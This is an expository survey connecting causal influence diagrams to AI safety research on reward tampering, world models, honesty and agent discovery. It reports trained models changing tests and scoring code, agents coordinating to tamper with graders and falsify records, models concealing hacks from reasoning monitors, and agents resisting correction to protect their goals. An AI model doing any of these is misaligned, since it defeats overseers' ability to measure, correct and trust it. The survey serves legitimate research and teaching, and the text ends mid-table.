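The paper's running example is a gridworld, a small board of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The reward at each time step is

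R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

At first, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects the function by setting Θ_diamond to 1 and Θ_rock to −1. Each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on it switches the parameter between 1 and −1. Walking around the user or stepping on a parameter tile counts as tampering.

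The board has one diamond and two rocks, so the reward per time step depends on what is in the goal area as follows:

| Reward function | Diamond only | Two rocks | Diamond and two rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (Θ_diamond = −1, Θ_rock = 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intended (Θ_diamond = 1, Θ_rock = −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Tampered (both parameters = 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it will observe. Its best policy is to set both parameters to 1 and bring all three objects to the goal area. It then observes a reward of 3 at each step, while the intended reward is −1.

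In the diagram, this possibility appears as the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The designers want the agent to get reward only through the state, along A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But the path through Θ₂ doesn't prove that tampering benefits the agent. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path would still exist, but the agent would have nothing to gain. Everitt and colleagues therefore use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals. To show that a standard agent can have one, they need the gridworld's specific numbers.

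An analyst also can't determine from the diagram which variable to call the reward function. In an ordinary MDP, the parameter tiles would be part of the state, and stepping on them would be a good strategy. Doing so is tampering only because the designers regard those tiles as a reward function that they did not mean the agent to change.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for programs that can rewrite their own code: the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. At step k, it maximises the sum over future time steps of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t). This change of subscript removes the arrow from Θ₂ to the rewards that matter to the agent at step 1. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

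The agent's objective now changes whenever its reward function does. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then remove them after the user corrects the reward function. The paper calls this time inconsistency, and its diagrams treat the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own objective. How the agent treats its reward function depends on whether it accounts for these future changes in its objective.

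An agent that takes changes to its reward parameters into account expects its later self to follow Θ₂, so it has an incentive to influence Θ₂. This incentive comes from the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where Θ₁ determines R₃. In the gridworld, this agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. By its current reward function, two rocks are worth 2 per step, while the diamond that a corrected agent would gather is worth −1. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents generally have this reason to protect their goals.

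The other version plans as if its later selves would keep following Θ₁, even though they won't. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt. In the diagram of what this agent optimises, no arrow leads from Θ₂ to A₂, so no directed path leads from Θ₂ to a reward. The agent therefore has no instrumental goal to change or protect its reward function. In the gridworld, it walks over the user's tile, gets corrected and gathers the diamond.

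This agent has no reason to look for the user, either. It is corrected only because the user stands beside its starting position. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect two rocks and never learn that anything was wrong.

Which version is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. The learning algorithm may also determine which version they get. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which evaluates an action by what the agent will actually do next, may naturally account for future changes, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will follow, may naturally ignore them.

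### One missed arrow

The claims about these agents depend on arrows that the diagrams leave out:

- **The reward function is private.** No arrow leads from the implemented reward function to a later state, so the world reacts only to what the agent does.
- **The reward function is uninformative.** It provides no evidence about how the state will change, which requires that no arrow leads from the intended function Θ* to the states.
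- **The reward is state-based.** The score for a time step depends on the state at that step, and not on which reward function the agent has by then.

An agent that considers its future changes needs all three assumptions if its only goal for the reward function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores those changes needs only the first and third.

Everitt and colleagues write that the three assumptions "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling", and Everitt's earlier work provides some evidence for this. A 2016 paper by Everitt and other co-authors treated all three as a single assumption called modification independence. A later analysis by Everitt and Hutter used causal graphs, but without decision or utility nodes, so according to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, the graphs needed separate theorems to support them.

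The analysis depends heavily on whether the reward function is private. The paper mentions an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. In a gridworld version, suppose a trader inspects the agent's reward function after the first step. The trader trusts only agents that value diamonds, so it puts two extra rocks in the goal area if Θ_diamond is 1. This adds one arrow, Θ₂ → S₃, which creates the path A₁ → Θ₂ → S₃ → R₃.

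The agent that ignores future changes had no reason to tamper before, but it now has an instrumental goal to step on the diamond tile. Under its current reward function, the two rocks on the board are worth 2 per step, and the trader's rocks would raise that to 4. It sees no drawback because it expects to go on collecting only rocks. An agent that considered the change would expect its later self to add the diamond, which would reduce the 4 to 3, but it would still tamper because 3 is more than 2. The original gridworld does not show this problem because nobody in it can read the reward function.

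The second assumption fails if Θ* influences the states as well as the implemented reward function. Θ* is then a common cause of both, which makes the structure a fork, so the reward function is evidence about what will happen. An agent that considers future changes to its reward function might alter it to see how the user responds, because the response could reveal something useful. The agent that ignores future changes wouldn't, because it plans as if it will never see its future reward functions.

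### Learning what the user wants

Both versions of current-RF optimisation treat a correction as something that happens to the agent. A direct learning agent instead tries to find out what the user wants. It maximises the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ*), even though it never observes Θ*. It treats what the user says and does as data, D_t, from which it can infer Θ*.

The agent can't influence Θ*, but it may be able to influence the data. Given assumptions like the three above, every directed path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, as in D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The data can therefore help the agent only by informing those actions, so the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make it more informative about Θ*.

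In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user because it expects more reward if it first learns what the user wants. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want the diamond and no rocks, or rocks and no diamond. Whatever it puts in the goal area, its expected reward is 0, because the two possibilities cancel out. If it visits the user first, it will earn either 1 per step by collecting the diamond or 2 per step by collecting the rocks, for an expected reward of 1.5 per step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy. It wouldn't update its estimate on data from a source it knew to be unreliable.

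The weakness of this design is that the agent never sees Θ*, so it can't learn from experience how the data relate to Θ*, and designers have to specify the relationship. One proposal is to assume that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but that assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. If the agent switches a parameter itself and then reads it, the reading doesn't depend on what the user wants, so it shouldn't change the agent's beliefs about what the user wants. If the designers forgot to model this, the agent would treat its own interference as evidence about the user.

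An incentive to gather information can also be dangerous. The paper's example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The diagram doesn't rule this out, because interrogation could make the data more informative.

### Counterfactual reward functions and twin networks

A different kind of learner tries to maximise Θ̃_t, the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, π_safe. Its designers choose π_safe to have as little influence on the user as possible.

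Everitt and colleagues represent this with a twin network, which Alexander Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994. A twin network draws the same causal model twice in one graph, once for what happens and once for what would have happened under an intervention. The copies share the noise terms and any other variables that the intervention cannot affect. A reader can use d-separation to check whether something in the actual world is evidence about the counterfactual one.

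In this case, the agent chooses the actions in the actual copy, and π_safe chooses them in the counterfactual copy. The two copies share the intended function Θ* and the initial state. Each reward's parents are the actual state S_t and the counterfactual reward function Θ̃_t. No arrow leads from the agent's actual actions to Θ̃_t, so the agent can't gain by manipulating the user. Under the same three assumptions, its only instrumental goal for the implemented function Θ_t is to make it more informative about Θ̃_t.

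The agent computes Θ̃_t in the three steps that the *Primer* teaches for counterfactuals. It infers Θ* from what has happened, replaces its own policy with π_safe, and predicts how the user would have changed the reward function. In the gridworld, π_safe walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects the diamond. The paper's pseudocode differs from the *Primer* in carrying over only Θ* and the initial state from the actual case and drawing everything else afresh, whereas a full structural causal model would carry over all the noise.

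The resulting reward is a nested counterfactual, with the same form as the number of clicks a recommender would get if users had kept their original opinions. It combines the states from one world with the reward function from another, so no experimenter can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues respond that the agent can learn from experience how the user updates the reward function, if the user does so in the same way in both worlds. This requires a stable user, but designers don't have to specify how data relate to an unobservable Θ*.

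The agent may also ignore a correction it ought to accept. Suppose it breaks something and the user changes the reward function in response. The agent disregards the change because under π_safe nothing would have broken and the user would not have made it. As a safeguard, the paper suggests that the agent ignore future changes to its learning process, just as one of the earlier agents ignored future changes to its reward function. It would then have no reason to stop the user from switching the learning off.

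### When the agent can deceive its own reward function

To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent and the reward function receive an observation O_t instead of the whole state. This observation depends on the state and on an observation function Θ_t^O, which might describe the position and condition of a camera. The path that allows tampering is A₁ → Θ₂^O → O₂ → R₂.

In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds it can see in the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to what it sees, as if it had taped a small picture to the camera lens. The standard agent covers its whole view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The fakes also block the agent's view, which would be a disadvantage in environments where it needs to see where it is going. If the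 reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one without losing any information, so its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

A history-based reward depends on everything the agent has seen and done, not only on the latest observation. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, designers could in principle reward the agent only for following that policy exactly. In this gridworld, that means one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. This argument needs no causal diagram. It also has little practical use, because designers who knew the right policy could program the agent to follow it. A history-based reward also doesn't prevent reward function tampering, because the original reward function can't penalise an agent that has already replaced it.

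A belief-based reward, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, depends on what the agent believes about the state. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can remember doing it, so its belief about where the real diamonds are, and therefore its reward, need not change. The agent forms its beliefs with a predictive model, which is another possible target for tampering. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the state is 1 rather than 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the predictive model changed from one to the other, the same reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

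An agent that considers this change may therefore want to preserve its predictive model. This incentive runs along the path A₁ → Θ₂^PM → A₂ → B₃ → R₃, where Θ₂^PM is the next predictive model and B₃ is a later belief. An agent that ignores the change has no such path if its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private.

However, this result concerns the predictive model, not the camera. In the full diagram in the paper's appendix, the observation still influences the belief, and the belief determines the reward. This leaves the path A₁ → Θ₂^O → O₂ → B₂ → R₂ intact, so the graphical test doesn't rule out input tampering. The solution works only if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds and the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. The paper argues that this is achievable in the gridworld because the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes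 later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict future observations. That argument is plausible, but it is about how the agent learns, and readers can't check it from the diagram.

The paper assumes that the agent summarises its history well. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models to recurring decisions. Its framework can represent how an agent forms its memories, including when the agent doesn't form beliefs rationally.

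Most of the reward tampering paper is accessible to someone who can trace directed paths and use d-separation:

| Design | What the argument rests on | Causal ideas needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | A path through the reward function or its inputs | Directed paths |
| Current reward function, considering changes | A path through the agent's later action | Directed paths, forks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | No path from the next reward function to reward | Directed paths |
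| Direct learning | All paths from the data pass through the agent's actions | d-separation, value of information |
| Counterfactual reward function | No path from actual actions to the counterfactual function | Structural causal models, nested counterfactuals |
| History-based reward | A suitable reward function exists | None |
| Belief-based reward | No path through the predictive model, plus accurate beliefs | Directed paths |

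### Tampering by trained models in 2025 and 2026

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that most agents weren't yet capable of serious tampering, but they expected the problem to grow as agents improved. Evaluators and AI companies have since reported many cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests advanced AI models, describes models from several developers that changed the tests or scoring code for their tasks, or obtained the answers. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did something like this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. After o3 produced a plan to do this, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

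Reports from 2026 describe more elaborate attempts. According to Rogero, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of task attempts on an early version of one benchmark.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their most common reason was to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some also tried to alter records of what they had done.

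Only some of this is reward tampering as the paper defines it. Changing the scoring code corresponds to influencing Θ_t, and falsifying records that a scorer might read corresponds to corrupting its inputs. Submitting a published solution is closer to gaming, because an agent can do it without affecting how its score is computed. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor, which judged that 63 per cent of one model's successful solutions on a coding benchmark came from retrieving a known answer.

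### How far the diagrams anticipated this

The diagram of a standard agent contains paths for both kinds of tampering, and trained models have since attempted both. Everitt and colleagues also doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. Rogero similarly concludes from recent incidents that developers usually can't prevent every form of cheating.

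The diagrams deserve only part of the credit, because Omohundro and others had warned years earlier, without using diagrams, about agents that interfere with their rewards. A path in a diagram also doesn't show how often a model will try to tamper. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, and the diagrams are compatible with either answer. Nor do the diagrams represent how a habit spreads during training, so they did not predict a result from Anthropic that Rogero describes, in which models that learned to game their rewards became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research.

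Causal diagrams are more informative when developers are considering a specific change to the reward. Suppose they let a model's written reasoning affect its score, perhaps to discourage it from planning to cheat. This adds the path output → written reasoning → reward, which creates a possible incentive to control what the reasoning says. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for its model Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run of this kind. Signs of reward hacking rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. Drawing the diagram beforehand would have given developers good reason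 to expect this result.

Whether reward belongs in the utility node is a harder question. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. Its cheating there is evidence of what it learned in training, where cheating presumably did raise its reward. A diagram of the evaluation with reward as the agent's utility would therefore, taken literally, show no reason for the agent to tamper.

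Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test a related possibility, that a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They change those beliefs, an intervention in the causal textbooks' sense, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version of o3 from late in training, before any safety training, broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

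These results make it more reasonable to model such a system as an agent that pursues what it thinks will earn reward, at least on tasks like these. But cheating alone doesn't establish that motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader will reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says a model might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it. A model that wanted to be deployed could gain by appearing harmless, but the tampering diagrams have no path for this incentive because their utility nodes contain only reward.

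The paper's designs are further from current practice than its warnings are. The remedies that Rogero reviews include tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' reasoning, and telling models during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that they don't learn to associate it with disobedience. None of these is among the designs in the table. Everitt and colleagues listed the next step as developing practical algorithms and testing them in experiments.

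One of the designs has a simple counterpart for coding tasks. Developers can copy the tests before a model starts work, keep the copy where the model can't reach it, and use it to calculate the score. The model can then edit the tests in its own workspace without affecting its reward, just as an agent that uses its current reward function gains nothing directly from changing the next one. The causal diagram can leave out the arrow from the model's edits to its reward only as long as the barrier around the copy holds, and Rogero reports that OpenAI's models gained administrator control of an internal software system while still in training.

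## Research on world models, agency and honesty that needs more causal theory

Incentive analysts usually draw the causal diagram themselves and put the training reward in the utility node. Several later papers examine what those analysts take for granted, such as what an agent has to know about its environment and how to tell which parts of a system are agents. Levine uses a delivery drone to explain why an agent's beliefs matter as well as its goals. Even with a harmless goal, the drone will leave a pizza in traffic if its map marks a motorway as the customer's address.

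The 50 or so pages of the *Primer* that prepare readers for the incentive papers are not enough for this research. The definitions and proofs in this research also use faithfulness, independent mechanisms and causal discovery, which *Elements* covers.

### Why an adaptable agent must know causes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it performs well after enough different changes to that environment. The changes are local interventions, a type of soft intervention that replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. For example, an experimenter might fix the value or add a constant to it. Because the new value depends on no other variable, the experimenter can define the intervention without knowing the causal graph. The theorem also covers mixtures, in which one intervention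 happens with probability q and another otherwise.

The agent knows which intervention has taken place and must choose a policy without further practice. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. If the agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every ancestor of its utility. An observer who knew the utility function and the variables could therefore reconstruct this causal model from the agent's choices alone.

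The proof looks for the point where the agent's best action switches. In the earlier umbrella example, an agent without a forecast should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 8/15, or about 0.53. Suppose an observer wants to know p, the chance of rain when somebody sets the air pressure to low:

1. The observer sets the pressure to low. The agent takes its umbrella, so p must be above 8/15.
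2. The observer mixes this intervention with one that keeps the weather dry. The pressure is low with probability q, so the chance of rain is q × p.
3. The observer raises q from 0 and finds that the agent starts taking its umbrella at q = 2/3. At that point q × p = 8/15, so p = 0.8.

When the observer sets the pressure to high, the agent leaves its umbrella at home. The observer then mixes in an intervention that makes it rain, and finds that the agent switches to taking the umbrella at q = 7/12. The chance of rain at that point is 1 − q(1 − p) = 8/15, which gives p = 0.2. Setting the pressure changes the chance of rain, so a directed path must lead from pressure to rain. An agent that had learned only correlations could fail tests like this, because correlations don't determine what happens when somebody sets a variable.

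For larger graphs, the proof starts at the utility and works backwards. It identifies how each variable would behave if an experimenter fixed all the others, which reveals the variable's parents. Richens and Everitt rely on faithfulness here, but the weaker condition of causal minimality seems to be enough, because fixing all the other variables leaves no second path that could cancel a parent's effect.

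The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. It fails if a variable affects only the spread of another variable and the agent's utility depends only on that second variable's average. Changing the first variable then never changes the agent's best decision, so the agent's policies contain no information about it. Such cases, like effects that cancel exactly, have probability zero in randomly drawn models. They may be less rare in designed systems, because designers often use simple totals as rewards, and an agent can maximise an expected total without learning what affects only its spread.

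Real agents have some regret. Richens and Everitt prove that when regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and that the reconstructed graph may lack weak causal arrows. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

These results limit what a system can learn from data. In the earlier example, two platforms produced identical tables of interests, posts and clicks, although posts affected interests on one platform and the reverse was true on the other. Without further assumptions, no algorithm that learned only from such a table could produce an agent that coped with interventions on both posts and interests.

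Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their theorems require an agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorems also assume that the agent's decision affects its utility directly, without changing any other variable that influences that utility. This second assumption holds for a system that classifies images, but not for a recommender whose posts change users' opinions, or for most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove it, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a partial extension in 2025.

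Critics have doubted whether causal methods for fairness and safety are practical, because the necessary causal models are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, and that people can extract it. This reply is only partly convincing, because the extraction method requires the agent's utility function and its choices under a great many interventions. Someone who suspects that a trained system has a goal other than its training reward doesn't know its utility function.

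### What long goals require

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give the agent new goals instead of changing its environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's success rate on every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

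√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) and can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, its policy is enough to estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.01. But for a rare transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound with 101 sub-goals is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not need to know that the transition is possible.

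This proof also relies on finding where an agent's choice switches. Suppose a machine works 70 per cent of the time when a robot presses its button. The robot must press the button ten times and may choose between two goals, that the machine works at most r times or that it works more than r times. The goals require different first moves, so an observer can tell which one the robot has chosen. The robot should choose "more than 6" when r = 6, which has a probability of 0.65, and switch to "at most 7" when r = 7, which has a probability of 0.62. The switch shows that the median number of successes is 7, so the machine must work roughly 70 per cent of the time. More presses give a more precise estimate.

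The argument needs little causal theory beyond the standard model of reinforcement learning, and it doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nobody can infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. To reach a state at the next step, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to lead there.

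In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose X and Y are two features of the state that change in the same time step, and X causes Y. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action. Those probabilities are usually consistent with either causal direction, as chapter 4 of *Elements* explains. If somebody intervenes on Y, the agent also needs to know that this won't change X.

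Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also leave open what happens when the agent can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that question. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

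### Honest answers about hidden facts

An agent with an accurate model of the world may still not report what it knows. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to answer questions honestly, including questions about facts that its developers can't observe. Friedl and colleagues formalise this problem with two CIDs, one for the real environment and one for the agent's beliefs about it. They assume that both diagrams contain the same variables.

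An agent's answer about a variable is truthful if it matches the variable's real value, and honest if it is the value that the agent's model makes most probable given what the agent observes. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees who rely on their linesmen. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time and repeats one of their mistakes. Another wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and disallows a valid goal. Both referees are honest, but neither decision is truthful, because the first referee lacked information and the second had the wrong causal model.

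Honesty and truthfulness coincide if an agent is capable enough and its observations are enough to determine the answer. Given those observations, the true model assigns the right answer a probability of 1. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent's own model approaches the true one as its regret falls. Once its regret is low enough, the agent therefore assigns the right answer a probability above one half, so its best guess is always correct.

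Rewarding true answers may not produce an honest agent, because of goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent does well in training and remains capable elsewhere, but pursues a different goal there. Friedl and colleagues trace it to ambiguity in the training environment. Two utility functions may have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones outside training. Causal discovery has a similar problem when two graphs fit the same data. Assuming faithfulness doesn't help here, because the ambiguity is about the agent's goal, not the environment's graph.

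In their example, an engineer trains a system to predict whether code is correct. The engineer's labels are right for all the training code, but would be wrong for code with faults too subtle for people to notice. The goal of giving the correct label and the goal of giving the label the engineer would give fit the training equally well. An agent with the second goal is an evaluation simulator. It would label code with a subtle fault as correct even though it knew about the fault.

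The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof constructs two utility functions, one that rewards the truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator, and shows that they have the same optimal policies in training.

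The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If an engineer mislabels code at random one time in ten, the correct label is still the best prediction of what the engineer will say. But if the engineer always misses the same kind of fault, every optimal agent gives the wrong label for that fault and is therefore dishonest. With random mistakes, an optimal agent can be dishonest but doesn't have to be.

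Friedl and colleagues summarise the main theorem as showing that no strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. They define a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If researchers could show that a training method favours honest agents over evaluation simulators, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is, or rule out methods that examine the inside of the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, to provide feedback during training.

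They also acknowledge that their questions are only about the value of a variable, not about causal structure, and that an advanced system might use concepts that have no counterpart in its developers' model. The results that use Richens and Everitt's theorem are also subject to its restriction on what the agent's decision can affect.

### Finding the agents in a system

In the Q-learning example, two correct diagrams of the same system implied different incentives because the agent's boundary was in a different place in each. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses experiments to decide which variables are decisions. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agents as systems "moved by reasons". Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences.

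To test for this, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables for the mechanisms that determine the ordinary ones. In the recommender example, one mechanism variable is the rule for choosing posts, and another is the way clicks depend on posts and opinions. Changing a mechanism variable has the same effect as a soft intervention on the ordinary variable it determines.

The recommender got 0.6 clicks per user from inflammatory posts and 0.3 from neutral ones. Suppose an experimenter changes the click mechanism so that a shifted opinion lowers the chance of a click by 0.4 instead of raising it by 0.4. Inflammatory posts now get 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2 clicks. A retrained recommender would switch to neutral posts, so the graph needs an arrow from the click mechanism to the rule for choosing posts. If engineers had written a program that always shows inflammatory posts, its rule would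 stay the same and the graph would not have this arrow.

The principle of independent mechanisms rules out arrows of this kind, so a violation is evidence of an agent. Many causal discovery algorithms assume the principle, and Richens and Everitt note that this amounts to assuming that no agents helped produce the data. Readers who know the principle only as a background assumption from *Elements* will see it used here to test for agents.

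*Discovering Agents* gives three algorithms and proves them correct. The first uses data from interventions to draw a graph that includes the mechanism variables. The second turns this graph into a diagram with decision and utility nodes, and the third does the reverse. An analyst can therefore check a hand-drawn influence diagram against experiments.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which Everitt co-wrote, criticises this approach. It describes two versions of essentially the same causal model, one with mechanism variables and one without, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the first. The algorithm also assumes that some of the variables represent utilities, and it treats agency as something a system either has or lacks. The paper instead proposes a continuous score, calculated in an ordinary causal model, based on how well assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour. A graded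 measure fits Levine's examples of a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, and a chess program, which plans many moves ahead.

The first criticism is serious for anyone who wants a verdict that doesn't depend on how the analyst set up the model. Even so, asking whether a rule would change after retraining is a useful check on a diagram. The check can take a lot of resources, because a finished recommender may keep its old rule until someone retrains it.

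### Interventions before and after agents choose

Lewis Hammond and colleagues developed causal games, which extend Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams and give each agent its own decision and utility nodes. A structural causal game also specifies functions and noise, so analysts can use it to answer counterfactual questions. Benthall and Lujan reproduce a chart that arranges these models by number of agents and by whether they support questions about associations, interventions or counterfactuals.

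With several agents, it matters whether an intervention comes before or after they choose their policies. Suppose a creator writes a calm or an inflammatory post, and a platform sees it and decides whether to promote it. Promoting inflammatory posts brings complaints, so their value to the platform is negative:

| | Clicks for the creator | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post, promoted | 6 | 5 |
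| Inflammatory post, promoted | 10 | −5 |
| Either kind, not promoted | 1 | 0 |

The platform does best to promote only calm posts, so the creator writes calm ones. Suppose a regulator forces the platform to promote everything. If the creator has already chosen a policy, the post is still calm and gets 6 clicks. If the creator hears about the change before choosing a policy, the post is inflammatory and gets 10. Both cases involve the same intervention on the platform's decision, but in the second the creator's policy responds to it. Mechanism variables can represent this difference with an arrow from the platform's policy to the creator's.

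Readers also need some game theory, which neither the *Primer* nor *Elements* teaches. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone, and a game may have several. In one equilibrium of this game, the creator always writes inflammatory posts and the platform promotes nothing. The creator would get 1 click whatever it wrote, and the platform would lose by promoting the posts it sees. If the regulator intervened after the agents settled on these policies, the post would get 10 clicks instead of 6. A causal question about a game may therefore have more than one answer, even when the analyst knows every function and probability.

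### Decisions that recur

A recommender that chooses posts every day faces the same decision repeatedly, and users' opinions carry over from one day to the next. In May 2026, Benthall and Lujan proposed *structural causal decision processes*, which model this kind of repetition. Each period is represented by a structural causal influence model with two changes. Constraints limit which decisions are possible, as a budget limits spending, and some starting variables have no function or probability distribution. Those variables take their values from variables at the end of the previous period. A discount factor, which can vary, sets how much later utility counts.

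Benthall and Lujan's first example is a consumer who divides money between two periods. Only savings link the periods, so an analyst can find the best plan for the second period at each level of savings, then work backwards to the first. With 100 policies for each period, checking every pair means evaluating 10,000 combinations. If there are ten possible levels of savings, working backwards takes about 1,100 steps (100 × 10 for the second period, plus 100 for the first).

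This shortcut is valid when the linking variables are d-separated from the later utilities, given the later decisions and the observations available for them. In another version of the example, the consumer gets used to a standard of living, so high spending in the first period makes the same spending less satisfying in the second. Savings are no longer enough to link the periods, and the analyst must add first-period spending as a second link. A recommender could also need another link if a user's reaction to a post depended on earlier posts as well as on current opinions.

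The framework also makes memory explicit. Researchers who use a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that can't see the whole state, typically assume that the agent combines its past observations into accurate beliefs. Benthall and Lujan instead model a consumer who can't tell whether a rise in income is permanent and who chooses how precisely to remember past observations. More precise memory costs more, as it does for a firm that pays to store its data.

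So far the framework covers only one agent. Benthall and Lujan leave games to future work, along with algorithms for fitting the models to data. Their theorems concern finding optimal policies efficiently and don't include graphical tests for incentives. To find out whether a recommender gains from changing users' opinions over several months, an analyst would still have to solve the model and compare the reward with and without those changes.

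## Tutorials, courses and software that connect the books to the papers

The causality textbooks don't cover decisions and utilities, while the incentive papers assume that readers know most of causal theory. Members of the Causal Incentives Working Group have written two introductions that help to fill this gap. Carey, Fox and Everitt's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (2023) is a tutorial from the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), and the group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of five forum posts. Two other texts cover some of the same material for different readers. Levine's survey of September 2026 introduces mathematicians to AI safety, and Forney and Mueller's *Causal Inference in AI Education* (2022) offers lessons for people who teach AI.

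| | What readers need first | Order of topics | Main gap for incentive analysis | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
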